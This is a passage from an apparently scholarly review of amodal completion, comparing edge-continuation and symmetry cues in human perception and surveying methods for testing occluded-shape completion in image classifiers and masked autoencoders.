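A shape is simple only relative to some way of describing it. Van Lier and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Hatfield and Epstein's argument that nobody can test the global-minimum principle directly, because any test also relies on assumptions about what simplicity is.

For one pattern in the 1995 results, for example, every drawing in the second experiment that matched either completion was global. The plain count of hidden elements is 10 for the global completion and 9 for the local one, so the measure wrongly predicts the local one. Shortening the hidden string first lowers the global score to 8, which makes the prediction correct. Shortening the string is reasonable, but the researchers introduced it in the same paper that reported the drawings.

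In the theory's defence, the coding rules are the same for every figure, and a computer program finds the shortest code, so nobody can adjust the code to suit a particular result. Van Lier and colleagues also suggest considering only completions that repeat elements and regularities of the visible part, which would rule out arbitrary shapes. The defence is weaker for roughly regular shapes, because someone has to choose the categories. For example, Van Lier distinguished short from long edges for some of his figures but not others.

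Van Lier also stresses that the theory ranks interpretations and does not describe the steps the visual system takes. The evidence supports this modest version well, because people's choices depend both on how regular the whole shape is and on how much they have to add to complete it. The evidence does not show that the brain calculates anything like an information load.

### The missing arm in illusory figures

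Carrigan and colleagues raise a different objection by comparing an occluded figure with an illusory version that has the same visible contours and gaps. The occluded figure has three visible lobes, and people may report a fourth behind the occluder. Nobody sees a fourth lobe in the illusory version, where the completed figure appears in front. The researchers know of no illusory figure in which people see an added symmetrical part, or of any good evidence that familiarity creates illusory contours.

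The identity hypothesis holds that a single process joins edges in both occluded and illusory figures. If so, symmetrical completion must come from something that happens only under occlusion. Carrigan's team attribute it to recognition from partial information, since people have no reason to guess at a hidden part when nothing is hidden.

The argument depends on the identity hypothesis, and Singh's measurements of perceived shape cast doubt on that hypothesis. Fulvio and Singh (2006) also argue that illusory contours depend on the geometry of whole regions, not just on the edges near the gap. That makes illusory figures a less local case than the objection assumes, but it does not show that symmetry can add a part to them.

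There is also a simpler explanation for the missing lobe. An occluder hides whatever is behind it, so nothing in the picture counts against a fourth lobe there. In an illusory figure, the lobe would be in plain view, where the page is visibly blank. Kanizsa's triangle does have edges that cross blank paper, but each continues a visible edge at both ends, and most of the lobe's outline would have no visible edge to continue. A single process that weighed symmetry against the visible evidence could therefore add the lobe behind an occluder but not in an illusory figure, just as two separate processes would.

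## What people do when the two cues disagree

Drawings can't show whether people saw the hidden part or worked it out, so psychologists have used several other tasks with conflict displays. Some tasks record a viewer's immediate impression, others measure how an occluded figure changes the speed of another judgement, and one measures exactly where people place the hidden edge. The results differ, partly because the tasks measure different things and partly because experimenters used different figures.

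### Kanizsa's demonstrations

According to Carrigan and colleagues, Kanizsa was perhaps the first to explore conflict displays in detail, in a 1979 book. In one of his figures, a regular pattern suggests that the occluder hides the ends of two pentagons with a gap between them, but viewers see straight edges that run behind the occluder and join the two pieces. In another, viewers see a smooth curve that continues the visible edges, even though a different hidden outline would make the shape left-right symmetric.

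These demonstrations show how a figure looks at first glance, and anyone can check them. They establish that edge continuation can override regularity, but not how often it does, because Kanizsa chose the figures, and in the first one the edges line up exactly, the arrangement that people join most strongly. De Wit and van Lier recall that the evidence seemed for some time to favour local completion, until experiments published in 1994 favoured global completion.

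### Primed matching

Those experiments used a method that Sekuler and Palmer introduced in 1992. Participants see a figure, called the prime, followed by two shapes, and decide as quickly as possible whether the two shapes are the same. They decide faster when the prime resembles the shapes, so researchers can infer what participants see behind the occluder without asking them to describe it. When the prime stayed on for more than 200 milliseconds, an occluded object had the same effect as the complete object. Sekuler and Palmer concluded that completion develops over time, possibly after a stage at which vision represents only the visible fragment.

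Sekuler, Palmer and Flynn (1994) applied the method to conflict displays in *Local and Global Processes in Visual Completion*. They reported that global completion dominated and local completion played no large role. In a separate paper, however, Sekuler (1994) found that local processes dominated under limited conditions that depended on the figure's regularity and orientation. She rejected both purely local and purely global theories. Carrigan and colleagues also cite priming experiments by van Lier's group in which one ambiguous display primed both completions.

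An advantage of priming is that participants have little need to reason about the hidden part. Peta and colleagues showed a cue before the prime that either matched or did not match the upcoming shapes, and the cue had very little influence on the priming. But priming does not measure where participants perceive the hidden edge. A rough impression of "four lobes" might speed up a decision about four-lobed shapes as much as an exact outline would.

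Priming can also detect weaker effects than other methods. Carrigan's team note that ratings and priming tend to show some joining of edges that turn through slightly more than 90 degrees, while tasks with a right answer tend not to. One of their examples is an experiment by Guttman, Sekuler and Kellman (2003), who also stress that completion feels instantaneous but takes measurable time.

### Visual search

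In a search task, people look for a target among other items, and the experimenter measures how much each extra item slows them down. If extra items barely slow them down, the target has a feature that vision detects quickly across the whole display.

Rensink and Enns (1998), in *Early completion of occluded objects*, had people search for a notched square among whole ones. When the notched square stood apart from the disc beside it, each extra item added about 7 milliseconds to the search. When the disc touched the notch, so that the square seemed to continue behind it, each extra item added about 36 milliseconds. The notch was still visible, but people could no longer use it to find the square quickly.

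The experimenters then swapped the targets and the other items. This slowed the search with separate shapes to 20 milliseconds per item, which suggests that the notch had been helping people find the target. With touching shapes, the swap made almost no difference.

Rensink and Enns found no sign that vision fills in a visible contour or surface at this stage. They describe a "functional" filling-in, which links the pieces so thoroughly that people cannot quickly access the separate fragments. Their results are good evidence that completion starts early, but local and global cues largely suggest the same completion for a square behind a disc.

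Chen and colleagues used the cross, for which the two cues disagree. Their first experiment had three parts. In each part, half of the displays contained occluded figures and the other half contained simple shapes. The simple shapes were full symmetrical shapes in one part, locally completed shapes in another and bare fragments in the third. The occluded displays were the same kind throughout, so any difference between the parts had to come from the simple shapes.

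The 16 participants found the occluded cross in 572 milliseconds when the simple shapes were symmetrical, compared with 617 when they were locally completed and 623 when they were fragments. They also made fewer errors in the symmetrical part (4.8% versus 7.7%). In a second experiment, where the occluded figures appeared in a separate part, each extra item added 16 milliseconds to the search, the same as in a search for the bare fragment.

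Chen's group conclude that people searched with a mental template of the target, and that a symmetrical template was easier to form and remember. The results for the simple shapes support part of this explanation, because the full cross was the easiest to find when nothing hid it. But people found the visible local shape 50 milliseconds faster than the visible fragment, and this advantage disappeared when they searched for the occluded cross. They seem to have used the symmetrical completion and not the local one. The experiment therefore favours global completion, but only in people who had just been looking at full crosses.

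Other search experiments give more reason for caution. In one early study, people found a notched disc touching a square fairly efficiently when the display lasted 100 milliseconds but not when it lasted 250, as if vision first registered the fragment and then replaced it with a whole disc. *Amodal Completion in Visual Search* (2004) describes a follow-up that kept the same target but surrounded it with notched discs and had people look for a complete disc. If vision registers the fragment first, this search should be hard at 100 milliseconds and easy at 250. The opposite happened, so the time course depends on what else is in the display and what people are looking for.

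Wolfe, Reijnen and colleagues (2011), in *How does our search engine “see” the world?*, also found a gap between what people perceive and what guides their search. A vertical line normally stands out among horizontal ones. Two pieces that seem to continue behind an occluder can look like a single, clearly tilted object, but this perceived tilt does not necessarily guide attention as the vertical line's orientation does. Slow search is therefore weak evidence that people fail to see a completed shape.

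### Locating the hidden edge

Carrigan and colleagues measured the hidden contour itself, which none of these tasks does. They flashed a dot on the occluder and asked people whether it fell inside or outside the hidden object. They reasoned that people who perceive an edge should be able to say quite precisely where it is.

The first experiment used the occluded cross and a similar figure with rounded lobes, called Bumps. Thirty-five students took part, and the experimenters excluded three for failing attention checks. They told half of the remaining 32 to complete the figures locally, explaining that the object was not symmetrical and that its hidden edge continued the visible ones. They told the other half that the object was symmetrical. Each group handled cardboard versions of the figures, described the hidden edge, and then saw the occluder removed to reveal the shape they were meant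 to imagine. All participants drew the correct hidden edge before and after the computer task.

In each trial, the figure appeared for 400 milliseconds, with a small red dot on the occluder for the last 50. A patterned screen then replaced the figure, and the participant answered "inside" or "outside". The computer used the answers to move the dot between trials and find two positions for each figure, one where the participant would say "outside" about 71% of the time and one where they would say "inside" just as often. The distance between the two positions is the imprecision. A person with a clear idea of where the edge is switches from one answer to the other within a short distance.

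Local completers were more precise than global completers by 22.25 arcminutes on Bumps and 29.40 on the cross. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree of visual angle, so at the viewing distance of 60 centimetres these differences are about 4 and 5 millimetres on the screen. Imprecision also varied less among local completers, with a standard deviation of about 3 arcminutes on both figures, compared with 16 and 23 among global completers.

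Individual global completers misplaced the edge by about 32 arcminutes on Bumps and 39 on the cross, but they erred in different directions, so their average position did not differ reliably from the correct one. Local completers missed by about 9 arcminutes on Bumps and 4 on the cross. Most of their error on Bumps came from a shared bias. They consistently placed the curve slightly too far in, as if it were flatter than the geometry predicts. The same bias appeared with a mirror-image version of the figure.

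The later experiments used figures chosen to rule out other explanations. In the Cookie figure, the hidden edge either bulges outwards (local) or curves inwards like a bite (global), so the two completions are nearly mirror images and lie about equally far from the visible edges. The triangle's hidden corner is acute, so the edges that form it are not relatable. The Vase and Candy figures have an obvious symmetrical completion but no relatable edges, so no local completion can interfere.

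| Figure | Imprecision with local completion (arcminutes) | Imprecision with a symmetrical or familiar shape (arcminutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Bumps | 7.8 | 30.0 |
| Cross | 5.3 | 34.7 |
| Cookie | 8.4 | 14.4 |
| Triangle | none possible | 61.1 |
| Triangle, more of it visible | none possible | 48.3 |
| Vase | none possible | 22.5 |
| Candy | none possible | 16.6 |

Boselie and Wouterlood used a figure similar to this triangle in their critique of relatability, arguing that anyone can see a triangle there. Carrigan's group reply that people may well report a triangle but have only a vague idea of where its corner is. The size of this effect is hard to interpret, because when two lines meet at a narrow angle, a tiny error in the direction of either line moves the meeting point a long way. Even someone who continued both edges quite accurately could be very uncertain about where the corner is.

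### Whether the instructions create the difference

Carrigan's participants completed the figures as instructed rather than choosing a completion themselves. The instructions ensured that each group had a definite shape in mind, but they also meant that the task measured how well people can place an edge described to them, not which edge they would have seen unprompted. If the cross naturally looks like a T on its side, the local group only had to report what they saw, while the global group had to imagine an arm they did not see.

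Other research gives some reason to take this objection seriously. In *The three rules of mountaineering and amodal volume completion* (2025), participants drew the unseen part of a mountain lower, on average, in a perceptual task than in a knowledge task. Evidently, people can give different answers about the same hidden region depending on whether they are asked what they see or what they know.

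The Vase and Candy results partly answer the objection. With no local completion to interfere, imprecision was still about two to three times as high as the worst local result. But it was lower than for people who completed Bumps and the cross globally, so interference may have increased the imprecision in those cases.

Participants in the local group could also have done well on the cross without completing anything, because the local edge is a straight line between two visible points and they only had to judge which side of it the dot fell on. The end of a fourth arm has no such landmarks. In the Cookie figure, where the two hidden edges had similar positions and shapes, the difference between the groups shrank to 6 arcminutes, and local completers were not reliably closer to the correct edge. The 6 arcminutes may understate the true difference, however, because some global participants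 said that they saw the rounded edge first and then allowed for the bite. Their reports are perhaps the best evidence in the study that local completion happens even when people try to complete the figure globally.

The experiments are good evidence that edge continuation gives more precise positions than symmetry does, but the figures of 22 and 29 arcminutes probably exaggerate the gap. It is less clear whether the vagueness of symmetrical completions means that people are guessing. Carrigan and colleagues point out that people can locate elements of symmetrical dot patterns to within about 4 to 12 arcminutes, so a perceptual process that used symmetry could be precise. However, both halves of those patterns are visible. Van Lier's account of rough regularities, which he treats as part of perception, also predicts vague edges.

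### Priming by figures that people cannot see

If symmetrical completion depends on deliberate thought, it should disappear when people do not know that they have seen a figure. Kimchi, Devyatko and Sabary (2023), in *Perceptual organization and visual awareness*, tested this by making the prime, an occluded figure, invisible. They alternated red and green versions of it every 10 milliseconds for 300 milliseconds, so that the two colours fused into a uniform dark yellow. Participants then saw a clearly visible shape and pressed one of two keys to say whether it was the local or the global completion. In a separate check, they identified shapes hidden in the flicker no better than chance.

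The experimenters compared responses after the occluded figure with responses after a neutral prime made of two small squares. For each of four shapes, 27 people saw the invisible version and 18 saw a visible one.

| Shape behind the occluder | Axes of symmetry | Completions primed when visible | Completions primed when invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc with four rounded bumps | 2 | Local and global | Neither |
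| Disc with two round bites | 2 | Local | Local |
| Five-pointed star | 5 | Local and global | Neither |
| Octagon | 8 | Global | Neither |

The results are useful because a single method gave three different outcomes. Kimchi's team chose the octagon because it has many axes of symmetry and because its hidden edges would meet at 90 degrees, which connects them only weakly. The star is familiar and highly symmetrical, but its edges line up across the occluder, and the global completion had no advantage. The results for the two shapes that primed both completions are less certain, because the visible part of each shape belongs to both possible targets and might have helped people respond to either one without any completion.

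The disc with bumps resembles a figure for which Sekuler, Palmer and Flynn found clear global completion. Kimchi and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in results. The earlier figure was squarer and had four axes of symmetry, its occluder seems to have covered somewhat more of the contour, and the task also differed. They can't say which of these mattered.

Completion without awareness occurred only for the bitten disc, and only locally. The invisible prime made responses to the local shape about 8 milliseconds faster, compared with 21 milliseconds for the visible one. This small effect would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided statistical test, as would the visible octagon's global effect. In both cases the prime's effect differed reliably between the two targets, which makes the results more believable, but they need repeating.

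Kimchi's group accept that local completion can occur without awareness and that global completion apparently cannot, but they do not accept that this makes the two different kinds of process. Like Peta and colleagues, they separate symmetry from familiarity, and they suggest that using a more complex property of the figure may simply require awareness. The star and the bumps did not prime even their local completions, which supports this caution. If joining edges were fully automatic, a competing symmetrical shape should not have stopped it.

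### Timing and location in the brain

Brain recordings can show when and where a completed shape begins to affect activity. Thielen and colleagues reviewed such studies in 2019. In one set of recordings, responses associated with local completions came at about 124 milliseconds and those associated with global completions at about 125, compared with 119 for the physical shape. The one-millisecond difference between local and global completions is too small to show that local completion comes first.

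The mismatch response, which the brain produces when something in a sequence is unexpected, gives a better clue. When the two cues conflicted, this response was weaker to the local completion than to the global one, at around 180 to 230 milliseconds towards the back of the head and 270 to 350 milliseconds further forward. The local shape was apparently closer to what the brain expected.

Researchers agree less about where in the brain completion happens. In monkeys, some cells in the first visual area, V1, respond to a bar hidden behind an occluder about as quickly as to a visible one. In people, one brain-imaging study found that V1 and neighbouring V2 represented the visible fragment after 100 milliseconds and the completed shape after 250. A similar study found that they represented only the fragment at 300 milliseconds. The lateral occipital complex, a later visual region that helps people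 recognise objects, responds to occluded objects much more consistently.

Symmetry also has its clearest effects in later areas. Rampone and colleagues note that V3, V4 and the lateral occipital region respond to it, while V1 and V2 do not. Edge continuation could therefore begin earlier than symmetrical completion, though it wouldn't necessarily finish earlier. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes responses to completed parts as slightly delayed, which suggests signals spread sideways from the visible parts or return from later areas.

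A recent experiment with objects in depth found similar timing. In *Stereoscopic presentation of masking occluders reveals the time course*, Turro-Serrano, Pidaparthi and Tong (2026) showed 17 people pictures of animals broken up by horizontal bars. Placing the bars in front of the animal improved recognition, but the benefit became significant only when the picture lasted 107 milliseconds. People only had to name the animal, so the experiment cannot show which contour they completed.

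In *Amodal completion across the brain*, Thielen, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) compared edge continuation with knowledge of familiar objects. They showed 34 people pictures of fruit and vegetables with a black bar across the middle. For an apple, continuing the edges behind the bar gives one unnaturally long apple, whereas knowledge of apples suggests two ordinary ones with a gap between them. For a banana, both cues suggest one long banana. After each occluded picture, participants saw one of the two possible completions. Brain regions usually respond less to a repeated shape, so a weaker response to the second picture suggests that a region had already represented that completion.

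The lateral occipital complex responded more weakly on average to shapes that fitted the edges and to shapes that fitted knowledge. The early visual cortex showed no difference. For apples and similar fruit, where the cues conflict, the lateral occipital complex responded almost equally to one long fruit and to two separate ones, at 1.118 and 1.127. Nearly all of the difference came from bananas and similar objects, where one completion fits both cues and the other fits neither.

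This pattern makes sense if the two cues have roughly equal influence and cancel out when they disagree, and it would be hard to explain if only one of them mattered. It is weak evidence about symmetry, though, because people know an apple's normal shape from experience, and a long apple can be as symmetrical as a round one. The absence of an effect in early visual cortex is also weak evidence, because the experimenters' broader analysis did not detect even ordinary repetition effects there.

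### Which completion wins

Which cue people follow depends on the figure and on what they have seen recently. They are most likely to complete a shape locally when its visible edges line up or join in a smooth curve, as in Kanizsa's figures and the bitten disc, and globally when the whole shape has many axes of symmetry and the edges join poorly, as in the octagon. Van Lier and colleagues' drawings also show that people choose symmetry less often when the occluder hides more of the shape. Chen's participants benefited from a symmetrical cross only when they had been seeing full crosses.

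The two cues seem to be nearly balanced for the cross. People can place its local edge precisely, but they can also use its symmetrical form to find it, and similar figures have primed the global shape. Because people's preferences shift with the figure and its surroundings, a network that always or never restored the fourth arm would not match them. Researchers who test networks on these tasks need human answers for the same figures, preferably from a comparable task.

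There is good evidence that edges and symmetry make different contributions. Edges can fix the position of a hidden boundary to within a few arcminutes, and people agree closely on where it is. Symmetry affects what shape people treat as present, but the outline is much less definite. Two separate processes would explain this difference well, but so would a single process that combines a more precise cue with a less precise one. The single-process account more easily explains why the cues compete.

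The stronger claim, that symmetrical completion is only an educated guess, has less support. An occluded octagon speeds up responses to a whole octagon after just 300 milliseconds, even though nobody has asked what is behind the occluder. This doesn't prove that people see the missing corner, but it is more than one would expect if they were only reasoning about it, as they would about what is in a kitchen cabinet.

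## How completion is measured in a network

People can draw a hidden edge or say which side of it a dot falls on, but an image classifier can't, so researchers measure completion in other ways. They compare the activity that different pictures produce inside the network, check whether that activity follows the same pattern as human search times, or train a small program to read a shape from it. If the model is a masked autoencoder, they can also score the picture it produces.

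*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) presents a free toolbox for experiments of this kind. Its images recreate 30 findings from psychology, including amodal completion, and its code generates new images and tests networks on them. Controlled images like these can separate cues, such as texture and shape, that lead to the same answer in ordinary photographs. Most comparisons between networks and people use ordinary photographs, so a network that relied on texture could predict brain activity in a person who relied on shape.

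Vision-language models can answer questions about a picture, but earlier pictures can affect their answers. When Biscione and colleagues tried GPT-4 soon after its release, it sometimes called an airplane a banana if it had just processed a picture of a banana.

### Comparing distances inside the network

Each unit in a layer responds to an image with a number, called its activation. The distance between two images' lists of activations measures how differently the layer responds to them. To get the Euclidean distance, researchers subtract one list from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Cosine similarity instead compares the patterns of activations regardless of their overall strength, and equals 1 when the patterns match.

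Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, used distances to turn Rensink and Enns's search experiment into a test for networks. The test uses three displays: a whole square beside a disc, a square partly covered by the disc, and a notched square with the disc standing apart. People are slow to find the occluded square, which suggests that it looks more like a whole square to them than the notched one does.

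In a layer that responds in the same way, the occluded display should be closer than the notched display to the whole one. If d_occluded and d_notched are the two distances from the whole display, the occlusion index is

(d_notched − d_occluded) / (d_notched + d_occluded)

If d_notched were 8 and d_occluded were 2, the index would be (8 − 2)/(8 + 2), or 0.6. An index of 0 means that both displays are equally far from the whole one in that layer, and a negative index means that the notched display is closer to it than the occluded display is. The paper's main text describes positive values as human-like, but its methods section prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would reverse the sign.

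To calculate the index for people, Jacob and colleagues use 1 divided by the search slope as the distance, where the slope is the extra search time for each added item. Rensink and Enns's slopes of 7 milliseconds for the notched square and 36 for the occluded one would give distances of 1/7 and 1/36, and an index of 0.67.

Pixel differences between the displays can raise or lower the index before the network does any processing. Suppose the disc covers 1,000 pixels, 250 of them on the square in the occluded display, and its position is the same in the whole and notched displays. The whole and notched displays then differ by only the 250 pixels of the notch, while the whole and occluded displays differ by 2,000 because the disc has moved. If distance is the number of changed pixels, the index is −0.78. A layer that mostly copied the image would therefore seem strongly unlike human vision,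 and with a different layout it could seem human-like for equally trivial reasons.

The remedy is to calculate the index for the pixels too, and for an untrained network with the same structure. Such controls need care, as a result from Jacob's team shows. Cells in high-level visual areas tend to respond to several objects with the average of their responses to each one. The team's untrained network matched this rule perfectly, but only because almost any picture produced the same activity in it.

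To separate local from global completion, researchers would need a display where the two conflict, such as the cross. They would then compare the occluded figure's distance from a full cross with its distance from a T on its side.

### Matching human search times

An index tests one prediction at a time, but researchers can also measure a network's distances between many pairs of images and check whether they correlate with how different the images look to people. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people searched for the odd one out in arrays made from 32 objects, covering all 496 possible pairs. The experimenters used 1 divided by the search time in seconds as the perceptual distance, so a half-second search gives a distance of 2 and a two-second search gives 0.5. Average search times from the two halves of the participants correlated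 at 0.91, which gives a rough standard for judging how well a network matches people.

*Using compositionality to understand parts in whole objects* explains that search times may be a better measure of how different two objects look than people's ratings, because a search has a correct answer and doesn't require each person to invent a scale. If people respond once they have gathered enough evidence, 1 divided by the search time also estimates how fast the evidence builds up.

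But *Predicting how surface texture and shape combine in the human visual system* points out two weaknesses in the measure. The distance between the same two images changes with the number of items on the screen, and the search time includes choosing and pressing a key. If the key press takes 0.3 seconds, the two searches above themselves took 0.2 and 1.7 seconds, so one distance is 8.5 times the other instead of 4 times. Search slopes largely avoid this second problem, because a constant delay does not affect them.

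Cherian and Arun (2024), in *What do we see behind an occluder?*, adapted the method to completion. They made pairs of displays with identical edges up to the occluder and swapped the hidden parts, so that some completions matched the visible part, as when a spiky object stays spiky, and others did not. They then tested which set of completed shapes better reproduced the pattern of search times for the occluded displays, and ran an equivalent analysis on networks.

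*Amodal statistical completion of occluded objects*, an earlier abstract, reports that for one set of shapes a network's distances correlated at 0.92 with the likely completions and 0.81 with the unlikely ones. Both sets of completions share the same visible parts, so one would expect both correlations to be high, and only the difference between them is evidence about the hidden part.

A model can also do the visual search itself. *Amodal Completion of Occluded Objects in Deep Neural Networks* describes tests of a search model, built on the classifier VGG-16, on four completion tasks from human studies. This makes the model's task more like the human one, but a failure could come from how the model searches rather than how it represents occluded shapes.

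### Training a readout

Distances can miss information about a hidden shape because they also include units that respond to the occluder or the background. A readout, also called a decoder or linear probe, can give more weight to the useful units. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, and the total determines the output. Researchers train only these weights and keep the network fixed.

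Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018) discuss a task suited to measuring completion, in which viewers decide whether a figure is fat or thin. Separate pieces suggest the figure's sides, which either bulge outwards or curve inwards. People find the task much easier when they use the completed shape than when they use the tilt of individual pieces. A readout might use the tilt just as easily, so its correct answers are convincing evidence of completion only if it could not have learned that cue in training.

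One safeguard is to train the readout on whole objects and test it on occluded ones, as *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* does. Researchers could train a readout to distinguish full crosses, Ts on their sides and notched fragments, each beside a grey rectangle, and then show the network the occluded cross. Without the fragment as an option, the readout would indicate a completion even if the network had not made one.

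A readout's wrong answers are hard to interpret because the readout itself may be at fault. Biscione's group trained readouts to estimate the sizes of shapes and then tested them on visual illusions. Many did poorly on the new arrangements, and some gave negative sizes. The researchers suspect that the readouts were too simple or needed more training. A readout should therefore pass a test on new shapes in full view before it is tested on occluded ones. Even then, a correct answer shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it to classify objects.

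### Scoring a reconstruction

A masked autoencoder fills in the gap, so researchers can compare its output with the local and global answers directly. For the cross, they draw one reference picture with a straight edge and another with the fourth arm. They subtract each reference from the model's output, square the differences and average them over the pixels. This gives two mean squared errors, MSE_L for the local answer and MSE_G for the global one. Li and colleagues combine them into a preference score:

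P = (MSE_L − MSE_G) / (MSE_L + MSE_G)

A score of 1 means the output matches the global answer exactly, and −1 means it matches the local one. On the cross, the original model had average errors of 0.2245 against the local answer and 0.0496 against the global one. The formula then gives 0.1749/0.2741, or about 0.64, so the output was closer to the global answer, which has a fourth arm.

These averages cover the whole masked region, whereas Li's team calculate P only where the two answers differ. Including pixels where the answers agree pulls the score towards zero, because any error there is the same for both and therefore cancels out in the numerator but adds to the denominator.

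A faint arm can also get a P score close to that of a confident one. If black is 0 and white is 1, a missing black arm that the model paints dark grey, at 0.2, has squared errors of 0.64 from white and 0.04 from black, and a score of 0.88. Intermediate greys are likely in a model trained to minimise squared error, because they give the lowest expected error when the model cannot determine whether a pixel should be black or white.

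P counts only the pixels where the arm should be, so a model that filled the whole gap with black would score 1 on a black cross without drawing an arm. Li's team used both dark shapes on light backgrounds and light shapes on dark ones, so a model that always painted black would average zero. But a model that always extended the background colour would score −1 on both, without continuing any edge.

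Measuring the edges in the output can catch such cases. For figures like Kanizsa's, Li's team detect edges in the reconstruction and compare them with the expected contour, allowing an error of two pixels. Precision is the share of detected edge pixels that lie near the contour, and recall is the share of the contour that has a detected edge nearby. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

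With an invented precision of 0.6 and recall of 0.9, F1 is 0.72. An evenly black gap contains no edges and scores 0.

Whichever of these scores is used, a withheld patch differs from a visible occluder. The model has to put something in the gap, so it cannot give the mosaic interpretation. If the encoder received the grey rectangle, there would be no gap to fill. People may also respond differently when the occluder is missing, as Bregman's letter fragments suggest, so a fair comparison would include people who see the same picture with a piece missing. *The recognition of partially visible natural objects* (Johnson and Olshausen, 2005) studied human recognition with and without the occluder.

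### Choosing the layer and the pictures

Researchers can look for an effect in each of a network's dozens of layers, which gives them many chances to find one. Jacob's team counted an effect as present only if it appeared in the last fully connected layer, which the network uses for classification. Some effects appeared in earlier layers and then vanished. In their main results, Biscione's group reported the layer with the largest effect because readers are used to that approach, but they called it uninformative in their appendix.

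They also warn against relying on statistical significance. Their tests treat each image as a participant, so a large set of images can make a tiny difference highly significant. Standardised effect sizes can mislead too, because networks' responses vary much less than people's.

The occlusion index can hide the same problem. Suppose a layer's cosine similarity to the whole display is 0.97 for the occluded display and 0.96 for the notched one. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the index is 0.14, even though the layer barely distinguishes the three displays. Plotting the raw values for every layer, as Biscione's group do in their appendix, shows how small the differences are.

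A network may also fail because the flat test shapes look unlike its training photographs. Jacob's team reply that people respond sensibly to artificial displays, often without having seen any before. That is a good reason to count a failure as a difference from people, but it doesn't show why the network failed. Before testing the occluded cross, researchers should check that the layer clearly separates a full cross from a T when neither is covered.

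### A checklist for comparing people and machines

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, advise researchers to:

- isolate the property they want to compare
- match the conditions for both systems
- distinguish a mechanism that is enough for a task from one that the task requires
- test whether the result holds in other settings
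- avoid assuming that a machine solves a task as a person would

Completion is hard to test under the same conditions in people and networks, because people's responses depend on how long they see the display. Most image classifiers process a picture in one pass, so they have no equivalent of viewing it for 100 or 250 milliseconds.

Funke and colleagues used a task that seems to need global information. Each image contained a main outline of three to nine straight lines, either closed or open, along with some shorter distracting lines. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained on photographs, by training it further on this task. It reached 99.95% accuracy on new images of the same kind, while people reached about 88%.

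When the researchers tested the network on 15 variations of the images without further training, its accuracy fell almost to chance on several that changed the width or colour of the lines. This suggests that it had not learned what a closed outline is. They also trained BagNet-33, which can only use evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and it still got close to 90% by relying on a flaw in the images. The distracting lines were all fairly long, so a short line with a loose end meant that the main outline was open.

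ResNet-50 apparently did not depend heavily on that clue, because it did well on a variation where BagNet-33 failed. The researchers therefore showed that the task did not require following the whole outline, but they did not show how ResNet-50 solved it.

Fine-tuning a network on occluded crosses would carry the same risk. If the correct label were "full cross", the network could learn to answer "full cross" whenever three arms meet a grey rectangle. Jacob's team argue that finding an effect in a network trained to produce it would be circular, although it would be interesting if the network could not learn it.

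## What image classifiers do with occluded shapes

In 2021, Jacob and colleagues tested VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, for 13 effects found in human perception or in the brain. One of these was the completion of occluded objects, which VGG-16 did not show. The network had been trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using 1.2 million labelled examples from the ImageNet dataset.

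### A square behind a disc

The test used displays like Rensink and Enns's, in which a disc covers part of a square. The occlusion index is positive for people, but it was negative in every layer of VGG-16, although it rose towards zero in the later layers.

A related test changed which shape was in front. People are slow to find a square that overlaps a disc among discs that overlap squares, but they quickly find the same difference in a flat pattern. If people complete whichever shape is behind, both arrangements contain a whole square and a whole disc, which would explain why they look alike. VGG-16's index was negative here too, and again rose towards zero.

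An untrained VGG-16 showed no such rise, so learning to classify photographs changes how the network responds to these displays. But the rise is poor evidence of partial completion. The disc has to move to cover the square, and that move will change the response less in a layer that is less sensitive to exact position, which could raise the index even if the network completes nothing.

Four other convolutional networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152) also failed both tests. A second copy of VGG-16, trained from a different random starting point, gave similar results to the first. The failure was therefore typical of classifiers of that period.

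Other results from the same study suggest a possible reason. People easily spot a drawing of a cuboid that faces a different way from the others, but they struggle when the same difference in lines appears in a flat pattern. None of VGG-16's layers showed this advantage for solid shapes. If the network does not represent depth in a line drawing, it may also be unable to treat the disc as lying in front of the square. Jacob's team suggest that networks might learn to handle occlusion if they were trained to judge three-dimensional shape.

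The researchers also made 49 figures, each a large shape built from copies of a small one, using seven shapes at each scale. People notice a change in the large shape more readily than a change in the small ones. An untrained VGG-16 also responded more strongly to the large shape, but the later layers of the trained network responded more strongly to the small ones. The team speculate that this is because ImageNet contains about 90 categories of dogs, which a network can tell apart only by fine detail. They did not test that idea, which would require training a network on categories that look very different. Whatever the cause, a network that gives little weight to overall shape seems unlikely to complete a figure by making it symmetrical.

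### Fat and thin figures

In *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018) looked for modal completion in AlexNet, a network from 2012. They used the fat-or-thin task, in which four notched discs, one at each corner, suggest the figure's curved sides.

The researchers replaced AlexNet's last layer, which had 1,000 category outputs, with a single unit that signalled fat or thin. They trained only the connections to that unit, using 22,000 images in which a real curved line joined the discs. This gave the network a good chance to learn that the space between the discs matters. It misclassified only 2.7% of 2,128 new images of the same kind.

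To find out which parts of a picture influenced the network, researchers covered each test image with random light and dark specks and adjusted the figure's contrast until the network was right about 75% of the time. Specks on a part that matters tend to push the network's answer one way or the other, so the researchers correlated the brightness of the specks at each pixel with the signal that determined the answer, over 100,000 trials.

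When a real line joined the discs, both the discs and the line's path influenced the network's answer, but only the discs did when the line was missing. The network apparently judged the figure by the tilt of the individual discs. By contrast, Gold, Murray, Bennett and Sekuler found in a 2000 experiment that specks in the empty space between the discs influenced people's answers. They found the same for partly occluded figures.

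The method seems sound, because it picked out the line's path whenever the line was there. But it only shows what affects the final decision. The tilt of the discs was enough to solve the task, so the new unit might not have used an illusory contour present in earlier layers. The test also involved no occluder. Since the identity hypothesis is in dispute, a failure of modal completion does not prove that the network cannot complete occluded objects.

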